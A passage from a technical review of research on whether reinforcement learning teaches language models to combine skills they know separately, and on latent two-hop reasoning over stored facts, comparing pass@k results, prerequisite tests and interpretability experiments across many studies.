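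Gemma was the exception, rising from zero to a pass@1 of 47.6 per cent. Qu found in Gemma's training logs that, before reinforcement learning, the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 samples. Those few successes gave the algorithm something to reward. If the test problems were equally hard, Gemma could have solved only about 0.3 per cent of them, and a set of 150 would have contained no solvable problems about 64 per cent of the time. The test was too small to distinguish almost no support from none.

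This explanation fits the arithmetic, but it came after the result, so it is less convincing than a successful prediction would have been. It also means that two models with identical test scores and identical mastery of the parts can respond quite differently to the same training. To predict what reinforcement learning will do, a developer would need to sample from the actual training problems, in numbers similar to those training will use.

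A small amount of direct instruction in combining the operations made a much bigger difference. After 100 mixed examples, all three M2 models solved some problems, and reinforcement learning then raised their pass@1 by 27 to 43 points. With 300 examples, Qwen3 solved three-quarters of the problems on the first try before reinforcement learning began. The same 100 examples had no measurable effect on M1, so knowing G beforehand helped, even though it had produced no successes by itself.

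### How far the measurements can be trusted

The M1 models that saw 300 mixed examples exposed a problem with primitive coverage. They scored between 0 and 1 per cent when asked for G alone, so their coverage was practically zero. But they solved some mixed problems, and many more after reinforcement learning. Each of these problems contained G, and the program checked every intermediate string, so the models must have been applying G correctly. They had learned G only as part of a sequence and could not apply it when asked for it alone.

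*Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports a similar pattern with ordinary questions. Models sometimes correctly answer a question that links two facts but fail one of the simpler questions it seems to depend on. A failed test of a primitive may therefore show only that the model can't use the operation in that setting. This weakens the distinction between fragmentary and absent capabilities, because an evaluator could conclude that a part is missing when the model has it in a form the test doesn't detect.

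Qu also acknowledges that the experiments do not establish that coverage helps predict the results of reinforcement learning once support is known. The table contains two versions of Qwen2.5 with similar pass@64 scores, 9.3 per cent for M1 with 300 mixed examples and 7.3 per cent for M2 with 100. Measured coverage was close to zero for M1 and close to 100 per cent for M2. If coverage mattered independently, M2 should have gained more, but its pass@1 rose by 27 points and M1's by 39. The two versions differed in other ways, including the number of mixed examples, so this comparison doesn't prove that coverage is useless. A proper test would need many models with equal support and different coverage.

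So far, the main evidence for coverage is that it affects how much a model gains from worked examples. This still helps someone who wants to turn fragments into a skill decide whether to teach the parts or how to combine them.

A task can also usually be split in more than one way. G could count as one operation, or as finding the first digit, adding 3 and dropping any ten. A model that adds correctly but never drops the ten would get G right on strings that begin with 0 to 6 and wrong on those that begin with 7, 8 or 9, so its coverage would be perfect on some problems and zero on others. One evaluator might say that it has G but performs it unreliably, and another that it lacks a primitive. Conversely, a model that always saw F followed by G might have learned the pair as a single operation. Qu recommends testing every valid decomposition, which is easy with two invented rules but hardly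 possible for a task like writing a large program.

Everyday questions also require a model to work out the steps for itself. Liu, Fu and Wu (2026) studied this in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* using 2,417 questions that combine several facts. In one test, they gave models the smaller questions that make up each original question, along with their answers, and asked which steps depended on which. In another, the models also had to answer the smaller questions. In the hardest test, the models received only the original question and some background paragraphs.

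Some models were better at identifying how the smaller questions connect than at answering them, the reverse of the M2 pattern. GPT-5 scored 0.99 out of 1 for the connections but only 0.47 for its answers. Llama-3.1-70B, an older model, scored 0.90 and 0.63. The answer scores measure overlap with a reference wording, so they may understate what a model knew. Recognising how finished steps connect is also easier than carrying them out in sequence. Still, the results suggest that doing the steps and connecting them are separate abilities in natural tasks too, and that either can be the weaker one.

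When the models had to produce the whole plan, they did worse on longer questions. Llama-3.1-70B recovered 78 per cent of the correct connections in two-step questions and 34 per cent in four-step ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell only from 92 to 81 per cent. Qu's three models had between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters and followed sequences that the prompt spelled out. Their inability to combine two mastered operations is therefore poor evidence of how well much larger models would do on a similar task.

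### Supplying one correct answer at a time

Hu, Potetz and colleagues developed a related method for natural tasks in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026). They tested 12 models that accept images or video as well as text. People divided ten tasks into 46 smaller ones and specified which of those depended on others. To add up the dice in a picture, for instance, a model has to find the dice, identify each top face and count its spots before adding the counts.

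The researchers then ran each task with no help, with the correct answers to its prerequisites in the prompt, and with wrong answers in their place. They call this causal because they change what the model receives and measure the effect, rather than observing which errors tend to occur together. If A₀ is accuracy without help and Aᵢ is accuracy when the prompt supplies only prerequisite i, the benefit of supplying it is

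S = (Aᵢ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

or zero if the difference is negative. This is the fraction of failures that one correct answer repairs. A companion score, N, measures the fraction of successes that disappear when the model has every prerequisite except i.

One of their tasks is to put photographs in chronological order. Telling a model the camera's viewpoint raised its accuracy from 27 to 65 per cent, which gives an S of about 0.52, even though the model had scored lower on another prerequisite when each was tested separately. Across the tasks, supplying the single most helpful prerequisite produced 84 per cent of the improvement from supplying all of them. That figure is biased upward because the prerequisite was selected for having helped most. But in tasks with many prerequisites, supplying the most helpful one gave 76 per cent of the full improvement, while supplying the one with the lowest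 separate score gave only 36 per cent. The weakest prerequisite, which determines Qu's coverage, is therefore often not the one that most limits the model's performance.

On tasks that involve counting, arithmetic or causal reasoning, correct prerequisites raised average accuracy from 41 to 72 per cent. Hu and colleagues calculate that this removed 54 per cent of the errors. On spatial tasks, accuracy rose only from 56 to 67 per cent, and three-quarters of the errors remained. They conclude that many apparent reasoning failures start with mistakes in earlier steps, whereas spatial failures more often arise in the task itself.

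This is close to a handoff test, but the interpretation is different. Qu takes a large improvement as a sign that the model may be unable to join steps, while Hu and colleagues take it as a sign that the model got an earlier step wrong. Scoring the earlier steps separately can help decide between these explanations. In the digit experiment, those scores were near 100 per cent, so trouble joining steps is the better explanation. In the picture and video tasks, models averaged only 74 per cent on prerequisites that depended on nothing else, so ordinary mistakes must account for at least some of the improvement. However, Hu and colleagues warn that a model's answer to a separate question may not reflect what it relies on in the full task, and the M1 models that could use G only inside a sequence support this warning.

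Their method also includes a control that a handoff curve lacks. On the reasoning tasks, 10 of the 12 models did slightly better with wrong prerequisite answers than with no help, perhaps because the prompt showed them how to divide the problem. To see how much this mattered, the researchers gave two models the smaller questions without answers. Average accuracy across all tasks rose from 53 to 58 per cent, compared with 71 per cent when the prompt included the correct answers as text, so most of the benefit came from the answers. A similar control with F and G would give the model a wrong intermediate string and check whether it applied the next operation correctly to that string.

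Hu and colleagues, like Qu, depend on someone having listed the right parts. They don't claim that their lists are complete, and they use the same list for every model, however the model reaches its answer. If a list omits something the task requires, a model that lacks it will still fail when given the listed prerequisites, and the failure will look like a weakness in the final step.

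## When training assembles the pieces, and when it only strengthens what was there

Reinforcement learning has made language models much better at mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about how. Some think it only makes models produce correct solutions more often when they could already produce them. Others think it can also create skills by combining ones the model already has. The two views differ most clearly over fragmentary capabilities. If the first view is right, reinforcement learning should not help a model that can do every part of a task but never completes the whole.

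### More reliable, but on fewer problems

Most of the case for amplification comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems, sampling up to 1,024 answers per problem. The trained models did better with one answer per problem, but as the number of answers grew, the original models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9 points at 128 answers. In another experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved with one answer from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent but lowered the share solved at least once in 256 answers.

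Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@k at large k, because pass@k is an average over problems. Suppose a test has two problems and a model solves each of them on one try in ten. Training raises its success rate on one problem to nine in ten and lowers it on the other to zero. Its pass@1 rises from 10 to 45 per cent. But with seven or more tries the original model scores higher, and with 64 it would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model could never solve more than one. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains the crossover this way. The explanation fits what Yue and colleagues saw in one model they examined closely, where training increased both the number of problems with success rates near 100 per cent and the number with success rates of zero.

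High scores at large k could also come from lucky guesses. Answers in AIME, one of the mathematics competitions in the study, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model solved on fewer than 5 per cent of tries. The original model had solved 25 such problems in a set of school mathematics questions, and at least one of its correct answers had sound reasoning for 24 of them. The same was true of 5 out of 6 AIME problems, leaving out one unclear case. The crossover also appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. Luck probably explains little of the overall result, though the checks of reasoning covered few problems.

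The original model assigned the trained model's solutions about the same probability as the likelier of its own, though this comparison used only two problems. Distillation, which trains a model on long solutions written by a stronger one, instead raised the score at every k. A small model could therefore learn to solve more problems, but in these tests it did not do so from its own attempts.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning, as developers then practised it, mostly made existing solutions more frequent. It is much weaker evidence about fragments. If a model solves a problem a few times in a thousand tries, it can already produce a complete solution, so the problem doesn't test whether training would have assembled one from parts. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest that better exploration might change it. The amplification was also incomplete,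 since with each of six training algorithms, the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the original model's pass@256.

### Teaching the functions first and the combination later

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a task whose parts can be taught separately. The researchers wrote 25 functions that change a string of text, for example by removing its vowels or sorting its letters, and gave them uninformative names such as func_16. In the first stage, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general chat model, answered questions about single functions with the definitions in the prompt. The researchers then deleted the definitions and fine-tuned the model on its correct answers, about 116,000 examples, so it had to learn what each name stood for.

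In the second stage, the model saw only the functions' names, and some problems nested one function inside another, as in func_2(func_16(x)). Reinforcement learning rewarded only correct final answers. The researchers used different functions for training and testing at this stage, so the model couldn't succeed by memorizing particular pairs.

Reinforcement learning on single functions raised the model's accuracy on them to about 90 per cent, but accuracy stayed below 25 per cent on pairs and near zero on longer combinations. Training on pairs raised accuracy on new pairs to 64 per cent. It also raised accuracy on combinations of three functions, which the model had not practised, from about 5 to about 30 per cent, and on combinations of four from 1 to 15 per cent.

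After practice on single functions, the model scored near zero on three-function problems because it had trouble joining the functions. Its error rate on single functions would explain failure on only about a quarter of these problems. Yuan and colleagues used another model to sort the answers by type of mistake. After practice on single functions, the model ignored the combination entirely in more than half of its failures, for example by working through only one function. After practice on pairs, this mistake disappeared, and the most common one was carrying out a single function wrongly.

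However, the model already solved about 5 per cent of the three-function problems before the second stage. At that rate, a group of 16 attempts, the size these researchers used, contains both successes and failures about 56 per cent of the time. Two-function problems should be easier still, so the algorithm probably had plenty of successes to reward from the start. Llama must also have seen the notation for nested functions in ordinary computer code, although it had not been trained to nest these particular functions.

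On hard problems, the trained model's lead over the earlier model grew as both were allowed more answers. With combinations of five functions, it grew from 4 points at one answer to about 25 at 1,024. With one or two functions the lead shrank, as in the study by Yue and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues take the widening gap as clear evidence of a new skill, but it shows only that the earlier model's successes were very rare, not that they were impossible. If the two models' success rates were 4 per cent and 0.01 per cent, the gap would also widen for about the first 150 answers before it began to close.

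A transfer test gives better evidence that a model can learn a general skill of combining operations, which helps on another task only if the model already knows that task's basic operations. The researchers taught a model the basic operations of the Countdown number game as well as the string functions, then applied reinforcement learning only to strings. Practice on combined string functions raised its accuracy on three-number Countdown problems from about 17 to 35 per cent, while practice on single functions raised it only to about 20. A model that had practised combining string functions but had never learned the Countdown basics failed completely.

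Supervised training did badly in this study. Yuan and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers to the same pairs, and it reached only 15 per cent on new pairs and 2.6 per cent on triples. But those answers were limited to what the model could already find. Qu's models learned to combine operations when trained on a few hundred worked examples. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on program-written, step-by-step solutions to tasks such as inserting and deleting items in a list. The model did well on tasks of the length it had practised but much worse on longer ones, where reinforcement learning did better. Supervised examples can evidently teach a model to combine steps, but the skill may not extend to longer tasks as well as it does with reinforcement learning.

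### Joining memory with new information

In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied a combination closer to everyday use, in which a model must connect facts it remembers with facts in the prompt. One of their questions asks what the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor does for a living. The prompt names the editor, but the model must remember who her partner is. They chose this kind of task partly because a "new" skill in arithmetic tasks may be only a longer chain of the same few operations. Zhang, Neubig and Yue used arithmetic tasks like these in their 2025 study of the stages of training.

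The researchers invented thousands of people and 39 kinds of relation between them, such as spouse or mentor. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer questions from memory and, separately, questions from context, and then tested it on questions that needed both. Some followed a familiar chain of relations, some arranged familiar relations in a new order, and some included a relation that had never appeared in a training question. The model wrote out its steps. Accuracy was as follows:

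| Training | Familiar chain | New order | New relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate skills, supervised | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| About 181,000 combined questions, supervised | 90% | 76% | 18% |
| Separate skills, then reinforcement learning on separate skills | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| Separate skills, then reinforcement learning on 12,800 combined questions | 73% | 61% | 51% |
| Separate skills and combined questions together, supervised | 80% | 63% | 43% |

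Training directly on combined questions gave the best results on familiar chains but the worst on new relations, where learning the skills separately and then practising the combination worked best.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can create a combined skill only if the model already has both separate skills. When either was missing, the same training did not produce a skill that generalised well. They also fine-tuned other models on a small share of the combined questions until those models scored about as well as the one with both separate skills. Reinforcement learning then barely improved the fine-tuned models, but it nearly doubled the scores of the model with both skills. That model still outperformed its version from before reinforcement learning when each was given 512 answers per question. When the starting model had instead been trained directly on combined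 questions, the lead was almost gone by 32 answers. They call the first result synthesis of a skill and the second amplification.

The model had to know the separate skills fairly well before reinforcement learning could teach it to combine them well. After 1,000 steps of supervised training on the separate skills, reinforcement learning on combined questions worked poorly. After 2,000 steps it worked far better, although the model's score on combined questions before reinforcement learning had risen only moderately. That score was therefore a poor guide to how close the model was to learning the whole task.

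Once the model had both skills, Cheng and colleagues trained it on between 50 and 12,800 combined questions, and 50 were enough for a clear improvement. They were also enough with ordinary fine-tuning, so the first gains did not depend on reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on 12,800 questions, about 7 per cent of the full set, matched the average score of supervised training on the full set, at about 62 per cent. The table shows that the two resulting models had very different strengths.

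Assembly required little training here, partly because the model had little left to assemble. Its "atomic" training already included chains of two to five facts, all from memory or all from the prompt. It had not practised combining the two sources, but could already do so on a quarter to a third of the questions. The claim that reinforcement learning is necessary also looks too strong. Supervised training on everything together reached 43 per cent on new relations, not far below the 51 per cent reached with reinforcement learning. Cheng and colleagues consider that mixture less realistic, since examples of the combined task are often hard to collect.

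Their central comparison seems robust in small models, the largest of which had 3 billion parameters. Over three runs, a model taught the separate skills first scored an average of 49 per cent on new relations after reinforcement learning, compared with 32 per cent for one that began with combined questions. A small Llama model showed the same advantage. There was no clear difference when the questions only put familiar relations in a new order.

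### Better steps instead of a new way to join them

A skill may also appear new even though the way a model joins its steps hasn't changed. Wang and colleagues point out that a small gain in each step can greatly improve the result of a long task, because errors accumulate. If a task has ten independent steps and the model has a 0.80 chance of getting each one right, its chance of completing the task is 0.80^10, or about 0.11. If training raises the chance for each step to 0.95, an increase of less than a fifth, the chance of completing the task becomes 0.95^10, or about 0.60, which is more than five times as high.

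A model with a success rate of 0.11 would almost certainly solve the task at least once in 64 tries, so pass@64 would show that it could already do the task. The ability can be harder to detect when the model is weaker at each step. In the researchers' example, a model succeeds at each of five steps with probability 0.3, so it completes the whole task with probability 0.0024. It would have about a 73 per cent chance of failing 128 times in a row. If training raised its success rate at each step to 0.7, it would complete the task about one time in six.

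The test of this idea used four invented systems of algebra. One is based on the rotors of a cipher machine and adds letters by their position in the alphabet, so that A, C, Z combined with B, B, C gives B, D, B. Models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families were trained with reinforcement learning only on single-operation problems, 3,200 for each system, and tested on problems with two to five operations.

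The original models failed some of the test problems in all 128 tries. After training, 22.6 per cent of these problems became solvable, meaning that the models succeeded at least one time in eight, the threshold Wang and colleagues use. The average success rate on the newly solvable problems was about 60 per cent, far too high to be explained by chance variation in the earlier sampling. For the trained models and the original Qwen models, the product of the success rates on individual steps predicted success on the whole problem well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations they had already mastered.

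Wang and colleagues side with those who think reinforcement learning creates capabilities, because they count a capability as missing if exhaustive sampling never produces a solution. But their explanation requires a model that can already join steps, so it can't account for Qu's models, which performed both operations almost perfectly and still never combined them. Nor can it account for the Llama model that was 90 per cent accurate on single string functions and near zero when three were combined. Cheng and colleagues also found that more practice on the separate skills didn't help much, as the third row of their results shows.

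He and colleagues tested more directly whether practice on single steps helps with longer tasks, using operations on lists and other data structures. It helped only slightly when the longer task repeated one operation, and little or not at all when the task mixed insertions and deletions. In a harder task, where the model had to work out separate branches and then merge them, its performance was almost perfect on single steps but fell quickly to near zero on the whole task. Practice on whole tasks improved performance on those tasks and largely preserved or improved performance on single steps.

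They give two reasons. Small errors accumulate, as in the calculation above, and a longer task produces intermediate states that may never appear when a model is trained on the steps separately. The second problem was probably milder for Wang and colleagues, whose tasks had at most five operations, all of the same kind, while the other study's tasks had up to 30. General chat models may also have already been able to work through a short sequence of similar operations.

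### Why similar experiments disagree

Whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills seems to depend largely on whether the model already succeeds occasionally. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested this with chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. If supervised training had included two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. If it had covered only the separate sub-problems, reinforcement learning achieved nothing. The paper notes the tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues. A likely explanation is that their Llama model already combined functions occasionally.

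In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), most of the improvement in accuracy came during a warm-up on worked combinations of string functions, before reinforcement learning began. On combinations of four functions, direct reinforcement learning stayed below 3 per cent. The warm-up brought accuracy to about 40 per cent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50, with half as much training as the direct method had received. With a simpler set of functions that never change the length of the string, accuracy was 48 per cent after the warm-up and 61 per cent after reinforcement learning.

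A developer needs to know how a model's successes are spread across problems at the start, as well as its average success rate. Suppose one model solves each problem on one try in ten, while another always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 10 per cent. In groups of 16 attempts at a problem, the first model would produce a useful mixture of right and wrong answers about 81 per cent of the time, while the second would never produce one. Yue and colleagues use "coverage" to mean the range of problems a model can solve at all, whereas Qu uses it for individual operations. Differences in this range of problems might help explain why the models that Cheng and colleagues matched on average scores responded so differently, although Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the separate skills.

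Results also depend on whether the model has to work out for itself how to combine skills. In the string tasks, the prompt lists the functions in order. In the mathematics problems of *OMEGA* (2025), the model has to discover how to use two skills together. Reinforcement learning often raised accuracy on the separate skills above 69 per cent, but the gains seldom carried over to problems that required both. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports more success in programming. A model practised writing simulations with one feature each, such as gravity or a moving box, and then solved 60 to 70 per cent of problems with unfamiliar pairs of features, up from almost none. The paper suggests that a programmer can merge such features by joining pieces of code, whereas the mathematics problems require a new line of reasoning. The model's success rate stayed near zero on simulations with a qualitatively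 different kind of motion.

Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, also gave models a search problem. The models, which had up to 32 billion parameters, had to find a program that turns one coloured grid into another, using 119 basic operations. After supervised training on single operations only, reinforcement learning produced no two-step solutions. Worked two-step examples helped, but only if no single operation could do the same job. Flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally would not help, for instance, because rotating it by 180 degrees gives the same result.

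With 250 suitable examples, pass@64 on two-step problems reached 33.6 per cent. Reinforcement learning raised pass@64 by only about 2 points and made no measurable difference at 256 or more answers. It also failed to extend the skill to three or four steps, unlike in the string-function results. These results are the strongest evidence here that the difficulty is not confined to very small models, but Ma and Anand presented them at a workshop before releasing their paper and code. For natural tasks, He and colleagues report only preliminary signs that practice on whole tasks transfers better than practice on parts. Those signs come from a pilot in which models call software tools.

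Even when a model's ability to combine skills generalises, it may do so unevenly. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tracked the shapes of the expressions models built in Countdown. What models learned through reinforcement learning carried over to problems with more numbers and to shapes absent from training. But they learned shallow, balanced expressions before deeply nested ones, and they remained unreliable on expressions that nest to the right, such as 9 − (4 × (7 − 5)). A model can thus learn to combine operations while its skill remains fragmentary for particular arrangements.

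### Which results concern fragments

Comparing the whole task with its parts helps to separate these findings:

| Study | Before reinforcement learning | What the model mainly lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Solved many problems, given enough tries | Reliability |
| Wang and colleagues | Weak single steps, many longer problems unsolved | Reliable steps |
| Cheng and colleagues | Solved 24–35% of combined questions | Practice in crossing between memory and context |
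| Yuan and colleagues | Solved about 5% of three-function problems | A dependable way to join functions |
| Qu, Qwen models | Near-perfect parts, no combined successes | Any working way to join operations |
| Ma and Anand | No two-step successes | A way to find and join operations |

The crossover that Yue and colleagues found involves complete but rare solutions. So do most of the gains from making individual steps more reliable, even where 128 samples contained no solution, because a model that can do every step may still rarely finish the task when errors compound. The string functions and the combined questions are better examples of assembly, since the models had trouble combining the pieces, but in both cases they sometimes succeeded before reinforcement learning. In experiments where tests found no such successes beforehand, reinforcement learning alone usually achieved nothing. The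 exception was Qu's Gemma model, which solved the training problems so rarely that the test had missed its successes.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of the view that reinforcement learning creates new capabilities. When a model already combines skills occasionally but unreliably, reinforcement learning can do more than make the same answers more frequent. It can extend the ability to longer combinations and sometimes to other tasks. It has not reliably produced the first successful combination, but training on worked examples has, sometimes with only a few. Whether such training reveals a capability or teaches one depends on how much the model had to learn from the examples.

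## Facts a model knows separately but cannot join without writing them down

In most of the experiments on combining skills, a model could write down its intermediate results. For the question about the currency used at Angkor Wat, it could write only the answer, so it had to join two known facts inside the network. This is called latent two-hop reasoning.

Suppose a model has learned that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. A user asks, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" To answer without writing out the steps, the model must retrieve "Hay" internally and use it to retrieve "Showing". Each retrieval is a hop. Hay is the bridge entity, which is needed to find the answer but isn't mentioned in the question.

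This is hard to test with real facts, because a model can often give the right answer without joining them. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might work out the year and then the host. But it might also have seen her name near "United States" in many texts, or guess the United States because that is so often the answer. They therefore leave out questions whose starting point and answer may have appeared together in the training text. Another solution is to test models on invented facts.

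### Russ, Hay and 692 other chains

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, made up 693 chains like the one from Russ to Hay to Showing. They fine-tuned four chat models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) on the two facts in every chain as separate questions and answers, with each fact in 30 wordings. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-hop question, once with written steps and once with an immediate answer, so that the models could practise joining the facts. The test used two-hop questions about the other 243 chains, whose facts the models had learned only separately.

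All four models recalled the single facts perfectly. They also answered the new two-hop questions well when they could write out their steps, although GPT-4o did worse at this than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. When they had to answer immediately, none of them did better than chance.

A test that only counts right answers could miss a model that had begun to learn, so Balesni and colleagues also measured how much probability the two open models gave to the correct city. Throughout training, it was about the same as the probability they gave to a city taken at random from the other answers. Training on 450 joined questions, in 13,500 wordings altogether, produced no measurable progress on new ones.

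### When joining without writing worked

The same researchers found that models did better under some conditions. When they put both facts about a chain in the same training document and left everything else unchanged, Llama answered some of the new two-hop questions correctly without written steps. But this is weak evidence that it joined the facts. Balesni and colleagues point out that if "Russ" and "Showing" appear in the same document, the model can learn a direct association between them without using Hay.

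In another experiment, the researchers put the facts in the prompt, mixed with those of ten irrelevant chains, instead of fine-tuning the model. Llama again got some answers right. It did have to connect the facts here, but both were in the prompt, so it did not need to recall either from its weights.

The best evidence that models can join separately learned facts came from questions that combined an invented fact with a real one. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama facts about fictional people, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked questions that also required a fact from ordinary training, such as who created Nadia's favourite language or when it first appeared. No text could have linked Nadia to Scala's creator, so a shortcut could not explain success. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model recalled the invented fact more than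 99 per cent of the time and the real one about 65 per cent of the time. Without writing out steps, it answered about 20 per cent of the questions that required both. It could rarely have answered these without knowing both facts, so it seems to have joined roughly three in ten of the pairs it knew.

These results changed the emphasis of the work. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) cites it under an earlier title, *The Two-Hop Curse*, whose subtitle says that models trained on A→B and B→C fail to learn A→C. The later version still reports that failure as its first finding, but it also describes language models as "undeniably capable of latent two-hop reasoning" and warns researchers about both misleading failures in artificial experiments and misleading successes with real facts.

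### Why two stored facts may fail to connect

A language model's network is a stack of layers. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), the model runs through the stack once, from bottom to top, and each layer can use results only from the layers below it. Each token the model writes then goes in at the bottom and passes through every layer.

The layer where the network stores each fact therefore matters. Suppose it looks up Russ's spouse, Hay, in layer 20 and Hay's birthplace in layer 10. By the time it has retrieved Hay's name, it has passed the layer that could have used it. If facts ended up in random layers, the order would be right half the time, so a model should answer about 50 per cent of two-hop questions correctly, or more if it stores some facts in several layers. Balesni and colleagues found chance accuracy, so the order of the layers can't be the whole explanation.

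They also tried to make the model store the facts in the order it would need them. They trained the first fact of each chain only into layers up to the 12th of Llama's 32, and the second only into layers 12 to 24. They then trained the whole network on two-hop questions. Accuracy without written steps stayed at chance, but the procedure also made the model worse at recalling single facts, so the test was confounded.

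A further attempt added a training target that pushed the activity in layer 10 towards the name of the bridge entity on two-hop questions. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones, and its answers did not improve. The target also encouraged the model only to retrieve Hay, not to use Hay for a second lookup.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a more detailed explanation in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained small eight-layer networks from scratch on 40,000 invented facts, written as symbols. The training data also included 273,600 two-hop questions drawn from 38,000 of these facts. The networks saw the other 2,000 only as single facts. The researchers then tested every combination of the two kinds of fact.

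When both facts came from the larger group, the network first memorised its training questions, then answered new ones perfectly after much longer training. Later, it improved on questions whose first fact came from the group of 2,000, which it had never been trained to join with other facts. But when the second fact came from that group, accuracy stayed near chance however long training went on.

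Three measurements helped to explain the difference:

- Zhang and colleagues converted the activity at each layer directly into output probabilities, a technique known as the logit lens. By layer 5, the bridge entity was strongly present. Above that layer, the probability of the final answer began to rise.
- They replaced the activity that represented the bridge entity with activity for the same entity from a different single fact. As training went on, the network increasingly gave the right answer despite the swap, and this improvement coincided with its improvement on new questions. The first hop was therefore producing a form of the entity that the second could use.
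- They checked how well a single linear formula could predict the final layer's activity from that of layer 5. It worked almost perfectly for single facts but much less well for two-hop questions.

The last result suggests that the network stores a fact where it can reach it only from the written name. When it learns a single fact, such as Hay's birthplace, the lower layers look up the city from the name "Hay", and the upper layers only have to translate the result into output. When the question is about the birthplace of Russ's spouse, the lower layers have to identify Hay first, so the upper layers have to look up the city. They have learned to do this only for facts that appeared in two-hop questions.

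If this is right, teaching the upper layers to do the second lookup should help. Zhang and colleagues further trained only the fifth layer and those above it. The training data contained the 2,000 single facts, represented as internal activity rather than names, and no two-hop questions. Accuracy rose substantially on the questions the model had previously failed.

They also built a network that passes its activity through the same layers twice, so the lookup used for the first hop is available again for the second. This looped network scored 97 per cent when only the second fact had never appeared in a joined question, and 84 per cent when neither fact had. With natural-language facts, the scores were 79 and 66 per cent. These networks are small, but the repairs are stronger evidence than the measurements alone because they change the supposed cause and produce the expected effect.

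Balesni and colleagues had similarly hypothesized that training on single facts teaches a network to represent Hay in one form as an answer and in another as the start of a lookup, and that the first form may not work in place of the second. Imposing the right layer order would not fix this, because the network still learned the second fact from a written name.

The newer account may also explain why chains of one invented fact and one real fact worked, which surprised Balesni and colleagues. The real fact always came second in those chains, and ordinary text had probably given Llama some practice in using it as a second hop. Balesni and colleagues conclude that one real fact is enough, but they did not test a real fact followed by an invented one. The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that chains in that order would usually fail.

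### Practice with the particular facts

Karmim and colleagues found a similar limit in networks of up to 774 million parameters, which they trained on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had attributes such as a birthday and a university, as well as a friend and an enemy. The networks correctly answered more than 90 per cent of questions about single facts, but only 1 or 2 per cent of questions that needed two facts, such as when someone's friend was born.

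The researchers then added joined statements about some of the people to the pre-training text, in several formats. The best mixture raised accuracy to 76 per cent on questions about these people that had not appeared in fine-tuning. Accuracy for everyone else stayed at 1 or 2 per cent. Karmim and colleagues think the networks learned associations involving particular people rather than a general way to join facts.

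The format of the added text also mattered. Statements that spelled out every step, including the friend's name, did not by themselves teach the networks to skip a step, and accuracy stayed at 2 per cent. Statements that left out the name raised accuracy to between 54 and 71 per cent.

Karmim and colleagues conclude that people must appear in joined statements during pre-training before a model can reason about them in this way. However, everyone outside the selected group had friends and enemies who were also outside it. Both facts were therefore always unpractised, and the experiment can't show which of them caused the failure. Put together, the three studies point to the second:

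| Study | Practice joining the first fact | Practice joining the second fact | Accuracy without written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | 100% |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | Yes | Improves late in training |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | No | Near chance |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | No | Near chance |
| Karmim and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Up to 76% |
| Karmim and colleagues | No | No | 1–2% |
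| Balesni and colleagues, invented facts | No | No | Chance |
| Balesni and colleagues, invented then real | No | Probably | About 20% |

The two studies also gave models very different amounts of practice at joining facts. Balesni and colleagues trained on 450 joined facts and 1,386 single ones, while Zhang and colleagues used almost seven joined questions for every single fact. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge their proportion of joined facts may have been too low for a model to learn to join facts rather than memorise the answers.

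### How much data each extra hop requires

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how much training networks need to connect longer chains of facts. They trained small networks from scratch on facts about invented people, linked by relations such as "instructor" and "teacher". A three-hop question might be "Who is the teacher of the instructor of this person's adviser?" The training data contained every fact, and the test questions combined those facts in new ways.

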